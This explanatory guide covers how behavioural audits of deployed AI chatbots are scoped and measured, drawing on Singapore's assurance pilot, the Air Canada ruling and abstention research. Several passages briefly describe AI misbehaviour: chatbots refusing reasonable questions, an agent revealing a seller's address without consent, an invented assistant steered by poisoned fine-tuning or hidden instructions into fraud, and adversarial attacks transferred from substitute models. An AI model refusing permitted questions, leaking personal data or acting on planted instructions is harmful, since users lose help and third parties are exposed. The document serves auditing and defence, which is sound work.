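# Behavioural audits of deployed AI systems: how they are scoped and carried out for operators, and what they can establish

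## What is a behavioural audit of a deployed AI system?

In a behavioural audit, someone who did not build a deployed AI system judges its outputs and actions against stated criteria. The auditor gives the system questions and tasks like those its users bring, along with some meant to make it fail, then records and scores how it responds. The findings go to the organisation that runs the system, which usually also pays for the audit. A single contracted audit of one organisation's system over a fixed period is called an engagement.

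Most of these systems are built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce text. The company that trains the model is the developer. The operator is the organisation that puts an AI system into use for its staff or customers; laws and standards often call it the "deployer". The deployed system is what those staff and customers use, and it includes the model, its instructions, the documents it can search, its filters, its tools and its interface. Any of these can change what a user reads, so testing the model alone leaves much about the system's behaviour unknown.

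### One chatbot, from developer to traveller

Changi Airport Group in Singapore operates AskMax, a chatbot on the airport's website and app that answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The language model is one of the system's four parts, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025). An input filter first blocks off-topic or inappropriate questions. A retrieval module then searches the airport's own information for relevant passages, and the model writes a reply. This combination of searching and writing is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Finally, an output module checks the reply against content rules before the traveller sees it.

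A traveller might ask whether a pharmacy in the transit area is open at two in the morning. If the filter misclassifies this as a medical question and blocks it, the model never receives it. If the store holds last year's opening hours, the model can repeat them accurately and still give a wrong answer. If the output check is too strict, it blocks a correct answer. A good filter can also prevent failures, so a model that readily produces abusive text in a laboratory test may never do so in the deployed system. The developer's own test results for the bare model would not show any of these effects.

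Two firms tested the airport chatbot AskMax in 2025. PRISM Eval, from Paris, sent about 27,000 hostile prompts to a staging copy, looking for six categories of harmful content, and compared the results with those of bare language models. The comparison came with a warning that a system with retrieval differs considerably from a base model. Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, simulated about 100 conversations per topic and looked for toxic speech, hallucination (false or misleading statements) and over-refusal, which here meant declining a question although the airport's knowledge base held the answer. Testers cannot measure this kind of over-refusal on the model alone, because it lacks that knowledge base.

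The supply chain often includes another company. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, a US non-profit, took down Tessa, a wellness chatbot that had sometimes given harmful diet advice. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, an article by the consultancy ORCAA in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts that X2AI had built Tessa and customised it for the association. ORCAA advises auditing language models one use case at a time, starting where the stakes are highest, because their variety of uses makes them harder to audit than their technical complexity does.

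An audit can also find a fault without finding its cause. Verify AI tested a road-safety chatbot for an insurer and reported that the root causes of hallucinations were hard to understand without seeing the retrieval step (AI Verify Foundation, *Verify AI*, 2025). The access level is how much the auditor can see, from only the final answers up to the model's internals.

### Benchmarks, risk assessments, certificates and monitoring

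Several other kinds of check go by similar names. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with the desired outputs, and the score measures how closely a model's replies match them. Its main use is to compare models. ORCAA points out that a model whose training data included the benchmark may simply reproduce the answers, and that a benchmark stops being a good measure when developers optimise for it. A public benchmark also contains no questions about an operator's own refund policy. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, complains in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may just run open-source benchmark sets or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He accepts this only as a starting point. Auditors do use benchmarks, mostly for hazards that are similar across deployments, such as toxic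 language.

In a risk assessment, which comes before the audit, managers inside the organisation list what could go wrong with a system, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Testing is needed to find out which of these concerns are real. Any gaps in the list carry over into the audit. Legara, in *What boards should demand from AI*, warns company directors that an audit is only as good as the risk assessment before it.

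A management-system certificate attests that an organisation's practices for managing AI conform to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. A companion standard published in July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence of certification bodies. A company could legitimately hold the certificate while its chatbot gives customers the wrong deadline, because sound management practices do not guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

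An audit also ends, whereas continuous monitoring goes on while the system is in use. Monitoring software scores real conversations as they happen and raises an alert when something changes. Some tools serve both purposes. Leigh Bates of PwC notes in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) that an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's answers, can be used in initial testing and then in monitoring. But monitoring covers only what users happen to ask, while an auditor can test rare and awkward questions before a customer asks them.

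"Assurance" varies in meaning more than the other terms. Legara uses it as accountants do, for the formal conclusion that a qualified, independent party issues after an audit for readers beyond the operator, such as regulators and investors. Accountants have a standard for such work outside financial statements, ISAE 3000, under which a practitioner can give either reasonable assurance, comparable to a financial audit, or limited assurance, which is closer to a review. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) uses the word much more broadly, to include audits, certificates, benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), whether insiders or outsiders do the work. The narrow sense is safer because the broad one blurs the large difference between a test report for an operator and a signed opinion that outsiders may rely on.

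### The epistemic part of an audit

Some of a behavioural auditor's tests concern offensive language, data leaks or security. The rest examine how a system handles truth, evidence and uncertainty, and "epistemic audit" is a working label for this part.

Accuracy is the obvious component. Groundedness is whether the sources available to the system support its answer. A grounded answer can still be false, for example if it is based on a pharmacy's outdated hours. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, so about nine in ten of the answers it marks as 90% certain should be correct. Abstention is declining to answer, which a system should do when, and only when, the documents do not settle the question. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, for instance conceding that a fare is refundable because the customer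 insists that it is.

The label has no settled meaning and no agreed list of tests. Testers mostly work under narrower headings. The Starter Kit, a set of voluntary testing guidelines that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) put out for consultation in 2025, covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. It had no separate heading for calibration or sycophancy. An operator buying an "epistemic audit" would do better to judge it by its list of tests than by its name.

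### Why operators pay for one

The clearest reason for a behavioural audit is liability for wrong answers, and the usual example is a dispute with Air Canada over a few hundred dollars. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that customers could not claim after travelling. Moffatt bought tickets at $794.98 out and $845.38 back, applied for the refund on 17 November, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed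 to the link, and promised to update the chatbot, but the airline did not then give Moffatt a refund.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to show that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that loss followed. The duty came from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer.

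Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also argued that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site over another, or check them against each other. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

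A legal commentary on Mondaq stresses that the ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind US courts. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case is not evidence about language models in particular. The tribunal's reasoning still carries over to other cases, because it did not rely on any special law of AI. The facts are even more useful to auditors, because the wrong answer contained a link to the right one, and a tester who compared the chatbot's replies with the airline's own policy pages would have had a good chance of catching the error. Rivers did not have to decide whether a clean audit report would have counted as reasonable care.

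The same commentary describes a bank customer who types "I dispute this transaction" to a chatbot, which replies politely and correctly but never passes the message to the people who handle disputes. A test of accuracy or hallucination would miss this failure because nothing in the reply was false. Under the US rules on electronic transfers, a qualifying notice of error, spoken or written, starts a process that the bank must follow. Whether a chat message qualifies depends on its content, the channel and the bank's own procedures.

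Boards are a second source of demand. Legara advises directors to consider an independent audit for any system that significantly affects customers, employees or the public, and to ask what evidence supports the company's public claims that its AI is fair or compliant. Procurement and insurance are also plausible motives, since a corporate buyer can ask a chatbot vendor for test evidence before signing, and an insurer can ask for it before writing cover. There is much less on record about how often either happens than about liability.

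### The Singapore pilot and its successor

The best-documented body of such work comes from Singapore. In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that had AI applications. About half of the 33 participants were in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including Canada, Germany and the UK. Each application had to include at least one language or multimodal model and be live or intended to go live. The testers had to be external and to test the application itself, and checks of process compliance did not count. This is very nearly a behavioural audit, though the participants mostly called it testing.

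Sixteen of the 17 applications were live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served customers or citizens. In 12 cases the workflow included a human. Five of the 17 "deployers" were not operators in the strict sense, because they had built products for client companies to deploy. One of these was Fourtitude, which built a customer-service chatbot for public-sector and utility clients. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), Fourtitude's tester, AIDX, applied ten methods of attack to prompts on cultural, racial, religious and general safety topics, and sent only the high-risk, low-scoring replies to human experts.

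Each deployer chose which risks to focus on. Inaccuracy, including incomplete or inconsistent output, was the most common concern, chosen for 15 applications. Breaches of rules specific to the use case and unsafe content followed with nine each, then reputation and unfair bias with five each, security and data disclosure with three each, and a lack of transparency to users with one. There wasn't enough time to test some of the risks that deployers ranked high.

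Testers simulated realistic or unusual use in ten of the 17 engagements, wrote test sets for the particular application in nine, tried to break the application in seven and ran standard benchmarks in five. Most engagements used a few hundred test cases, and many took 50 to 100 hours of combined effort over two to four weeks. Human reviewers and LLM judges both scored outputs, one in 13 engagements and the other in 14, but the two figures are swapped between the foundation's text and its table.

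The AI Verify Foundation drew four recommendations from all this:

- Test what matters. A standard score for summaries may weigh every fact equally, but a summary of a colonoscopy report that gets the number of polyps wrong is useless whatever its score.
- Do not expect test data to be fit for purpose. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or generating it. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, and even those needed fresh annotation.
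- Look under the hood. At the same hospital the testing firm SoftServe checked the final recommendation and also the facts that the model had extracted on the way, and then ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline. When a summary scored badly, the extra checks helped to show where the fault lay.
- Use LLM judges, but with skill and caution. Human review does not scale, and an automatic judge needs careful instructions and regular comparison with human experts.

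These are lessons about method. IMDA and the foundation did not seek access to the test results, so the pilot shows how firms tested a hospital summariser but not how often the summariser was wrong. The participants had also volunteered, so they are a poor sample of operators in general. The pilot is a very useful record of practice, but it provides almost no evidence that deployed systems are reliable or that testing made them so.

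The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. Each engagement lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) states that the test results themselves stay confidential to the tester and the organisation under test, and that taking part brings no regulatory approval. Applicants must also add something new to the organisers' knowledge, such as an unfamiliar industry or type of risk. This requirement is sensible for learning, but it makes the case studies even less representative of the typical office chatbot.

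By May 2026 the count had reached 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. The list in the Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* shows that this total includes the pilot's 17, so the Sandbox itself had added 13. The additions include a chatbot that junior doctors can ask about diagnosis and medication doses, a legal research tool from the Singapore Academy of Law, an emotional-support chatbot for children, and an accounting application in which AI agents carry out steps of the work themselves.

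Pilot participants had asked for common standards, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. On 14 October 2026, the same day as the first accreditations of testing firms were announced, IMDA announced a separate guide to testing AI agents, as reported in AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). In the guide, IMDA asks testers to examine an agent's actions throughout a task as well as its final output. In one of its examples, an agent handling a marketplace sale gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

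## How is an audit scoped?

Scoping means deciding, before testing starts, what the auditor will examine and what the report may claim. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants in the Singapore pilot found that deciding what to test and what to leave out took real work. It makes sense to settle what the report may claim first, because every later decision depends on it.

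### The claim, the configuration and the users

An operator may begin with a claim such as "our chatbot is accurate", but nobody can test it without knowing which questions count, what the right answers are and how many mistakes would refute it. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, take up earlier researchers' argument that audits need explicit criteria that someone can verify, rather than vague judgements that a system is "fair" or "safe". In one of their examples, a finance system must not process a transaction above $10,000 without a human's authorisation. An epistemic audit can use similar claims, for example that whenever a customer asks for the refund deadline, the chatbot gives the one on the current policy page.

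Some rules take longer to check than an engagement lasts. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. An AI agent that pays after three months has complied, so an invoice still unpaid at the end of a two-week log is neither a success nor a violation. They allow a third value for such cases. If the operator wants a verdict within the engagement, the rule needs a deadline, such as payment within five working days.

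The next item to scope is the configuration, meaning the exact version and settings of each part of the deployed system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that train the most capable models, describes the mistake of testing one configuration, perhaps a staging copy, and treating the result as true of the live system. Operators can make this mistake just as easily. Small changes can make the result invalid for the live system even when the model stays the same. For example, an engineer may relax a filter, switch on a new tool or change the rules that send some requests to a different model. If those rules depend on the time of day, an auditor who tests only in the morning may never test the system that customers use in the evening.

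An "AI audit" may not cover the whole deployed system. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite an earlier count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. They screened 4,259 documents for work on audits of how a system's parts fit together and found 58, nearly two-thirds of which proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one. They ran their database search in November 2024, so it missed the Singapore pilot and other later work. They also take a rule from aviation, still a good one, that a fault arising at the system level needs a system-level test.

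Recording the configuration is hard because the company that runs the model may update it without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact model, configuration and documents behind it, which they say the field still lacks. In the meantime, an auditor can log whatever version name the developer reports and keep dated copies of the instructions and the document store. AI Verify Foundation expects participants in Singapore's testing sandbox to record the system's architecture, model details, risks, metrics and thresholds, which is a reasonable minimum.

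The scope also has to specify whose questions the auditor will ask. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, and that the auditor's choice among them biases the result. Questions that an auditor writes from an insurer's policy document will use words like "excess" and "indemnity", while a customer may type "how much do i pay if i crash". It's best to list languages and tasks individually. A good result in English is no evidence of a good result in Malay. Explaining how to cancel a booking and cancelling it are different tasks, and to test the second, the auditor has to check what happened to the booking.

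### What the auditor gets to see

An auditor who sees only a chatbot's answers can count the wrong ones, but needs to see more of the system to find out why they are wrong. The table below combines three overlapping schemes from Casper and colleagues, Dehghantanha and Homayoun, and the testing firm Verify AI. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* contains Verify AI's definitions.

| Access level | What the auditor has | What the auditor can learn | What the auditor can say about the cause of a failure |
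|---|---|---|---|
| No-box | Final answers only | Whether and how often the system fails on the questions asked | Very little: faults in the model, retrieval and filters can look the same from outside |
| Black-box | Answers and, on some definitions, the probabilities the model gave them | The same, plus some signs of how sure the model was | Little more than with no-box access |
| Grey-box | Instructions, logs, document store, retrieved passages, records of tool use | At which step an answer went wrong | Often whether the fault lies in retrieval, filters or tools, but not why the model itself misbehaved |
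| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, sometimes its training data | Whether the model contains a weakness that ordinary questions miss | Evidence of causes inside the model, though the methods are often approximate |
| Outside-the-box | Design documents, training details, the results of internal tests | Where to look, and what the company already knew | Clues that need testing |

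The terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" access are not used consistently enough to rely on in a contract. Verify AI classes output probabilities as black-box access, while Casper and colleagues class them as grey-box. Verify AI classes the system's instructions as white-box access, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun class them as grey-box. An operator and an auditor could therefore both agree to "grey-box access" and mean different things, so the scope should list each item the auditor will have access to.

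Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented incident to show how access affects diagnosis. A financial advice firm runs an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks, the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. An attacker might have poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model (train it further for this work), corrupted a document in the retrieval store, or hidden instructions in text that the assistant read. A model update or weak checks on the transaction tool could also explain the incident.

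The firm, which has grey-box access, compares prompts, documents, tool records and logs. It finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and that the transaction checks ran as configured. This counts against two of the explanations, and the firm reaches a medium-confidence finding. The model's provider has white-box access and links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples with high confidence. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs can show that the bad advice is systematic, but cannot tell whether it comes from the model or from the text it was given. The regulator then learns that the provider has already updated the model and that the original is no longer available to test.

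Nobody has yet tried this framework on a body of real investigations, as its authors acknowledge. They also wrote it for investigations after an incident, which they distinguish from audits. But an auditor who finds a wrong answer must also work backwards to the cause, with the same limits on access.

An operator that rents its model from a developer usually cannot grant white-box access, because it doesn't have the weights. It can share the instructions, the document store and the logs, and for a chatbot that answers from documents this is probably the access that matters most. An auditor can then trace a wrong answer to the search step if the right passage never reached the model, or to the model or its instructions if the passage did reach it and the answer contradicts it. This requires a record of the full text the model received, including its instructions and the retrieved passages.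 Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that this text is usually lost after the request unless someone logs it. The operator should therefore switch on this logging before the tests begin.

Outputs still have an advantage over every other kind of evidence, because they come from the system itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, because such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. It also treats the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is too strong for a deployed system, since the guarantee fails if the tested copy differs from the live one. Even so, a review of documents alone is not a behavioural audit.

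Casper and colleagues stress, conversely, that a finite number of questions can show that failures exist but cannot rule them out without further assumptions. In their example, an auditor who sees only outputs might test for sycophancy by asking the same question as a conservative and as a liberal, comparing the replies, and drawing conclusions from those examples. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two users. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander to either. They concede that such methods remain imperfect, and most operators' auditors will not have the access to try them.

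### Place, dates, thresholds and omissions

The parties also have to choose whether to test a staging copy or the live service. A staging copy lets the auditor send thousands of hostile prompts without disturbing customers, but the report must then include some evidence that the copy matched the live service.

The scope should give the dates of testing, because documents and models change. Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), accountants should consider relevant events up to the date of their report but have no duty to do further work after it. Someone who reads a November audit in March has to find out for themselves what has changed since.

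The length of an engagement also limits its methods. Gradient Institute's *Audit / Assessment* lists services ranging from snapshots of one to two weeks, based on interviews and documents, to a system audit of four to six weeks, which examines design documentation and performance measures. The descriptions do not mention sending new questions to the system, so an operator who wants a behavioural audit would have to ask for one.

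Then the parties have to define failure, and the usual difficulty is deciding how to count refusals. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 questions it should be able to answer. It answers 900 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and refuses 70. Its accuracy is 90% if refusals count as failures and about 97% if the auditor leaves them out. Both figures are defensible, and an operator who sees the results first will be tempted to pick the higher one, so the parties should put the definition in the contract before testing starts.

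The scope should also set the error threshold, which should depend on the harm an error could cause. An error rate of one in a hundred may be fine for café opening times but is intolerable for medicine doses. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Completeness is easy to miss in AI testing. If a criterion counts only false statements, a chatbot that states the refund rule correctly but omits the deadline will pass.

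The scope should list what the audit leaves out, since every audit omits something. An omission may be harmless, such as a voice channel that few customers use, or it may exclude the part of the system that customers complain about most. The IAASB's assurance standard requires practitioners to decline an engagement if they believe the client's restrictions would prevent them from reaching a conclusion, unless the law obliges them to accept. An AI testing firm that does not claim to follow the standard has no such duty, so the operator has to check for itself that its restrictions still allow the firm to reach a conclusion.

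### Three forms of conclusion

The last decision is what kind of statement the auditor will sign. A buyer of an AI audit can borrow three forms from financial auditing, which differ greatly in how much a reader may rely on them.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the auditor and the client agree on a list of procedures, and the auditor carries them out and reports the factual results. IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) excludes any opinion or assurance conclusion, so readers draw their own conclusions. The auditor must also warn in the report that further procedures might have revealed other matters. The client acknowledges that the procedures suit the engagement's purpose. The auditor does not vouch for the choice of procedures, but must decline the work if aware that they are inappropriate for that purpose, for example because someone selected them to bias readers.

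Limited assurance goes further, because the auditor reaches a conclusion. It is worded negatively, stating that, based on the work done, nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the subject falls materially short of the criteria. The IAASB accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion than in reasonable assurance, but the work must still raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The report must tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

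Reasonable assurance is the strongest form of assurance and requires more evidence than weaker forms. The auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states positively that the subject meets the criteria in all material respects. To do this, the auditor has to understand the organisation's relevant internal controls. If the conclusion depends on those controls, or if other procedures cannot supply enough evidence, the auditor must also test whether the controls work.

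Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 500 questions about refund deadlines and gets 12 wrong dates. Under agreed-upon procedures, the auditor reports 12 wrong dates out of 500 and describes the method. Under limited assurance, if the errors suggest a material problem, the auditor has to investigate until it is clear whether there is one. Under reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also examine how the operator updates its policy pages and checks the chatbot against them, and then give an opinion on the chatbot's answers about deadlines as a whole.

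Of the three, a typical AI engagement is closest to agreed-upon procedures, but it doesn't match them closely. IAASB expects different practitioners who carry out the same procedures to reach equivalent results. A count of broken links in citations would meet that requirement, but a count of "hallucinations" scored by an LLM judge might not, since another firm using a different judge could get a different number. AI testers also tend to design many of the tests themselves and to recommend fixes. That looks more like what IAASB calls a consulting engagement, where the client and the consultant agree on the scope and the work is generally for the client's use alone.

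The labels on the market don't help much in scoping an audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" for a combination of process checks and technical tests, partly because the word sounds more voluntary and less punitive than "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for frontier developers. "Limited" means an audit lasting from a few weeks to a few months, done mainly through queries plus a small amount of internal information. "Moderate" requires months and grey-box access, "high" requires years and white-box access, and "very high" means continuous verification designed to catch deliberate deception. An operator's chatbot hardly needs the upper levels, but they help to keep an audit's claims in proportion, since three weeks of questions cannot support a conclusion that requires years of oversight.

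An operator who wants a formal conclusion can ask for different levels of assurance on different aspects of a system, since IAASB allows a separate conclusion on each. In principle, an auditor could give reasonable assurance that a chatbot's citations point to the right pages, which is easy to check, and limited assurance that its answers are faithful to those pages. The auditor need not be an accountant, but anyone who claims to follow IAASB's standard must meet its requirements on ethics, quality control and competence.

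### An insurer's road-safety chatbot

Verify AI's work for a multinational insurer shows how an audit is scoped when the auditor can see almost nothing of the system. The insurer, which AI Verify Foundation does not name, had a chatbot that gave advice on safe driving. Anyone could use it on the company's website without a login. It searched a public document of about 200 pages to write its answers. The insurer worried mostly that bad advice would harm its reputation, and saw only a negligible risk of extra insurance claims.

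The access was no-box. The insurer did not tell Verify AI which model the chatbot used, or what filters it had added. The chatbot accepted questions of up to 300 characters and stopped answering after ten in a row, so the testers had to write scripts to manage the conversations.

The auditors ran three kinds of test on the chatbot. For the baseline, they split its source document into chunks of various sizes and had a language model write questions from each chunk. An LLM judge then checked whether the chatbot's answers matched the text, and a simple text-matching program checked the citations. For the stress test, they used outside documents and language models' general knowledge to ask about driving laws and habits that the document might not cover. For the hostile test, they could not inspect the chatbot itself, so they trained substitute models to imitate it, found attacks that worked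 on the substitutes, and tried those attacks on the chatbot. This took substantial computing infrastructure.

In a case study involving an insurer, AI Verify Foundation lists 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 from outside the document and 50,000 hostile ones. These total 160,000, although the case study also mentions "several hundred thousand" queries. The insurer's technical team spent about 8 hours in meetings. Verify AI spent about 38 hours: 8 setting up the platform, 10 designing tests and 20 on analysis. The tokens for generating test cases with commercial models cost under £1,000, excluding staff time and the open-source models that Verify AI ran on hardware it already had. Reading 160,000 replies in the 20 hours of analysis would have allowed less than half a second for each. Software did nearly all the scoring, and the result depends heavily on the LLM judges.

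In the audit, Verify AI reported frequent hallucinations and a refusal rate it found concerning. Many of the errors in the accuracy scores were refusals, and the chatbot often blocked reasonable questions about safety. This is useful for an insurer that wants people to drive better to know, and learning it took a day's worth of meetings.

Under this scope, Verify AI could not reliably determine why the system failed. When the system refused a fair question, the cause could have been a filter, the search or the model. Each would need a different repair, and Verify AI could not tell the insurer which one to make. Hallucinations were just as hard to trace without the retrieved passages, and Verify AI called explaining failures "slow and uncertain". A log of those passages would have made the cause clear in many of these cases, and the insurer could perhaps have provided one without revealing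 which model it used.

The audit left other questions open. The document was the baseline for correct answers, so a chatbot that repeated an outdated rule from it would have passed. The listed sources of test questions were documents, language models and attack software, with no mention of real users' questions, so the error rates may not match what drivers experience. The tests ran in a staging environment, although the case study at one point describes the target of the attacks as the in-production model. Verify AI did not know the model version, so it could not have told a later reader whether the chatbot was still the one it had tested.

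The published case study gives no scores or pass mark, as is usual in the Singapore programme. In accountants' terms, the citation check could have served as an agreed-upon procedure. The rest of the work was closer to consulting, and none of it counts as assurance.

### A specimen scope statement

Alder Row is an invented housing association whose chatbot answers tenants' questions about repairs. Its scope statement fits in a short table.

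| Item | Agreed scope |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a tenant asks how soon Alder Row must finish a repair, the chatbot gives the deadline in the repairs policy of 1 September 2026. |
| Configuration | The chatbot as it stood on 2 November 2026. An annex gives the model version, instructions, filters, tools and document store. |
| Users and tasks | Tenants asking in English or Polish. The auditor draws 450 English and 150 Polish questions at random from six months of tenants' messages. |
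| Access | Answers, instructions, retrieved passages and logs. No model weights. |
| Place and dates | A staging copy, from 2 to 13 November 2026. Alder Row confirms in writing that the copy matches the live service on 2 November. |
| Failure | A wrong deadline, or a refusal when the policy gives one. The limit is 2% of questions in each language. |
| Left out | Rent, complaints, other languages, phone calls, hostile prompts, and any change after 13 November. |
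| Conclusion | Facts only: the auditor reports counts and examples, with no opinion on the chatbot as a whole. |

Suppose the chatbot fails on 3 of the 450 English questions (0.7%) and 6 of the 150 Polish ones (4%). The report then has to tell Alder Row that the chatbot exceeded the limit in Polish. A single limit for all 600 questions would have hidden the problem, because 9 failures out of 600 is only 1.5%.

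Suppose instead that Alder Row removes Polish from the scope to save the cost of a Polish-speaking reviewer. The auditor asks the same 450 English questions, finds the same 3 failures, and reports a result within the limit. The numbers are correct, but they show only that the chatbot stayed within the limit on tenants' questions in English, in that configuration and on those dates. If Alder Row then announces on its website that an audit found the chatbot reliable "for our tenants", the claim includes Polish speakers, whose questions in Polish nobody tested. To prevent this, the auditor should put "in English" in the sentence that gives the result and list Polish among the omissions.

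## How does an auditor measure accuracy, calibration and sycophancy?

Alder Row's scope statement counts a wrong deadline and a needless refusal as the same kind of failure. That is fine for a pass mark, but a tenant who gets no answer can phone the office, while a tenant who gets a wrong one has no reason to. The auditor should therefore record wrong answers and refusals separately before calculating any percentages.

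### Right, wrong and refused

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 1,000 questions. It answers 790 correctly and 60 incorrectly, and refuses 150. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is 79%. Coverage, the share answered at all, is 85%. The error rate among answers is 60 out of 850, or 7.1%. Many studies also report a "hallucination rate", meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions, which here is 6%.

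*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate counts it as a right one. So an operator can lower the hallucination rate without improving the chatbot, as the next table shows.

| Version of the chatbot | Right | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy | Coverage | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers |
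|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 790 | 60 | 150 | 79% | 85% | 6% | 7.1% |
| A filter blocks half the answers at random | 395 | 30 | 575 | 39.5% | 42.5% | 3% | 7.1% |
| New instructions: refuse if in any doubt | 530 | 20 | 450 | 53% | 55% | 2% | 3.6% |

The random filter halves the hallucination rate without distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, so the error rate among answers stays at 7.1%. The cautious instructions roughly halve that error rate, an improvement the operator could truthfully advertise, but they block 260 right answers along with 40 wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so the report should always give coverage next to the error rate.

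Real models with the same accuracy can also differ in how often they hallucinate. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a correct description for 38.80% of the questions. Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% of the questions and Gemma declined under 3%.

The auditor also needs to know whether the system refuses the right questions. *I-CALM* (2026) tests this by letting the model answer or abstain, then making it give its best guess on each question it refused. If about 93% of our chatbot's guesses on the 150 questions it refused were right, the same rate as for the questions it answered, it did no better than refusing at random. If only 30% were right, it was mostly refusing questions it would have got wrong. A live chatbot may not guess on request, so the operator might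 have to change the instructions on a test copy, which would then differ slightly from the deployed system.

A model should sometimes decline to answer even when its guess would be correct. An audit of a chatbot that works from documents is better if it includes some questions that the documents settle and some that they don't. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) measures how often a model answers when it should abstain. When the supplied document is misleading, the study counts any answer as a failure, even a correct one, because it tests whether the model detects the bad source. It measures needless refusals separately, on questions that the model had answered correctly in a reference run.

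Refusals can be hard to recognise. For example, "I can't confirm that, but most customers get 30 days" is partly a refusal and partly an answer. The definition of failure in the scope should include a rule for counting such replies. The LLM judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025) agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so an auditor who relies on such a judge should read some of the borderline replies.

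### Groundedness and citations

The auditor measures groundedness by splitting an answer into separate factual statements and checking each against the passages that the system retrieved. The score is the fraction of statements that the passages support. If a chatbot replies that a pharmacy is on level two, closes at midnight and sells travel adaptors, but the passages support only the first two statements, the score is two-thirds.

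This score can't replace a measure of accuracy, since an answer grounded in an outdated document can be wrong. An ungrounded answer that the model draws from its training may be right, but the operator has no reason to expect the next one to be. The score also doesn't account for omissions.

Small invented details are easy to miss. In *OpenBehaviour*, the developer vimalnaran tested gemma-4-e4b, a small Google model. One reply correctly noted that its source had no title or web address. It then attached "Line Number: 1" to every claim, although the source had no line numbers. Someone who checked only the claims would have passed that answer.

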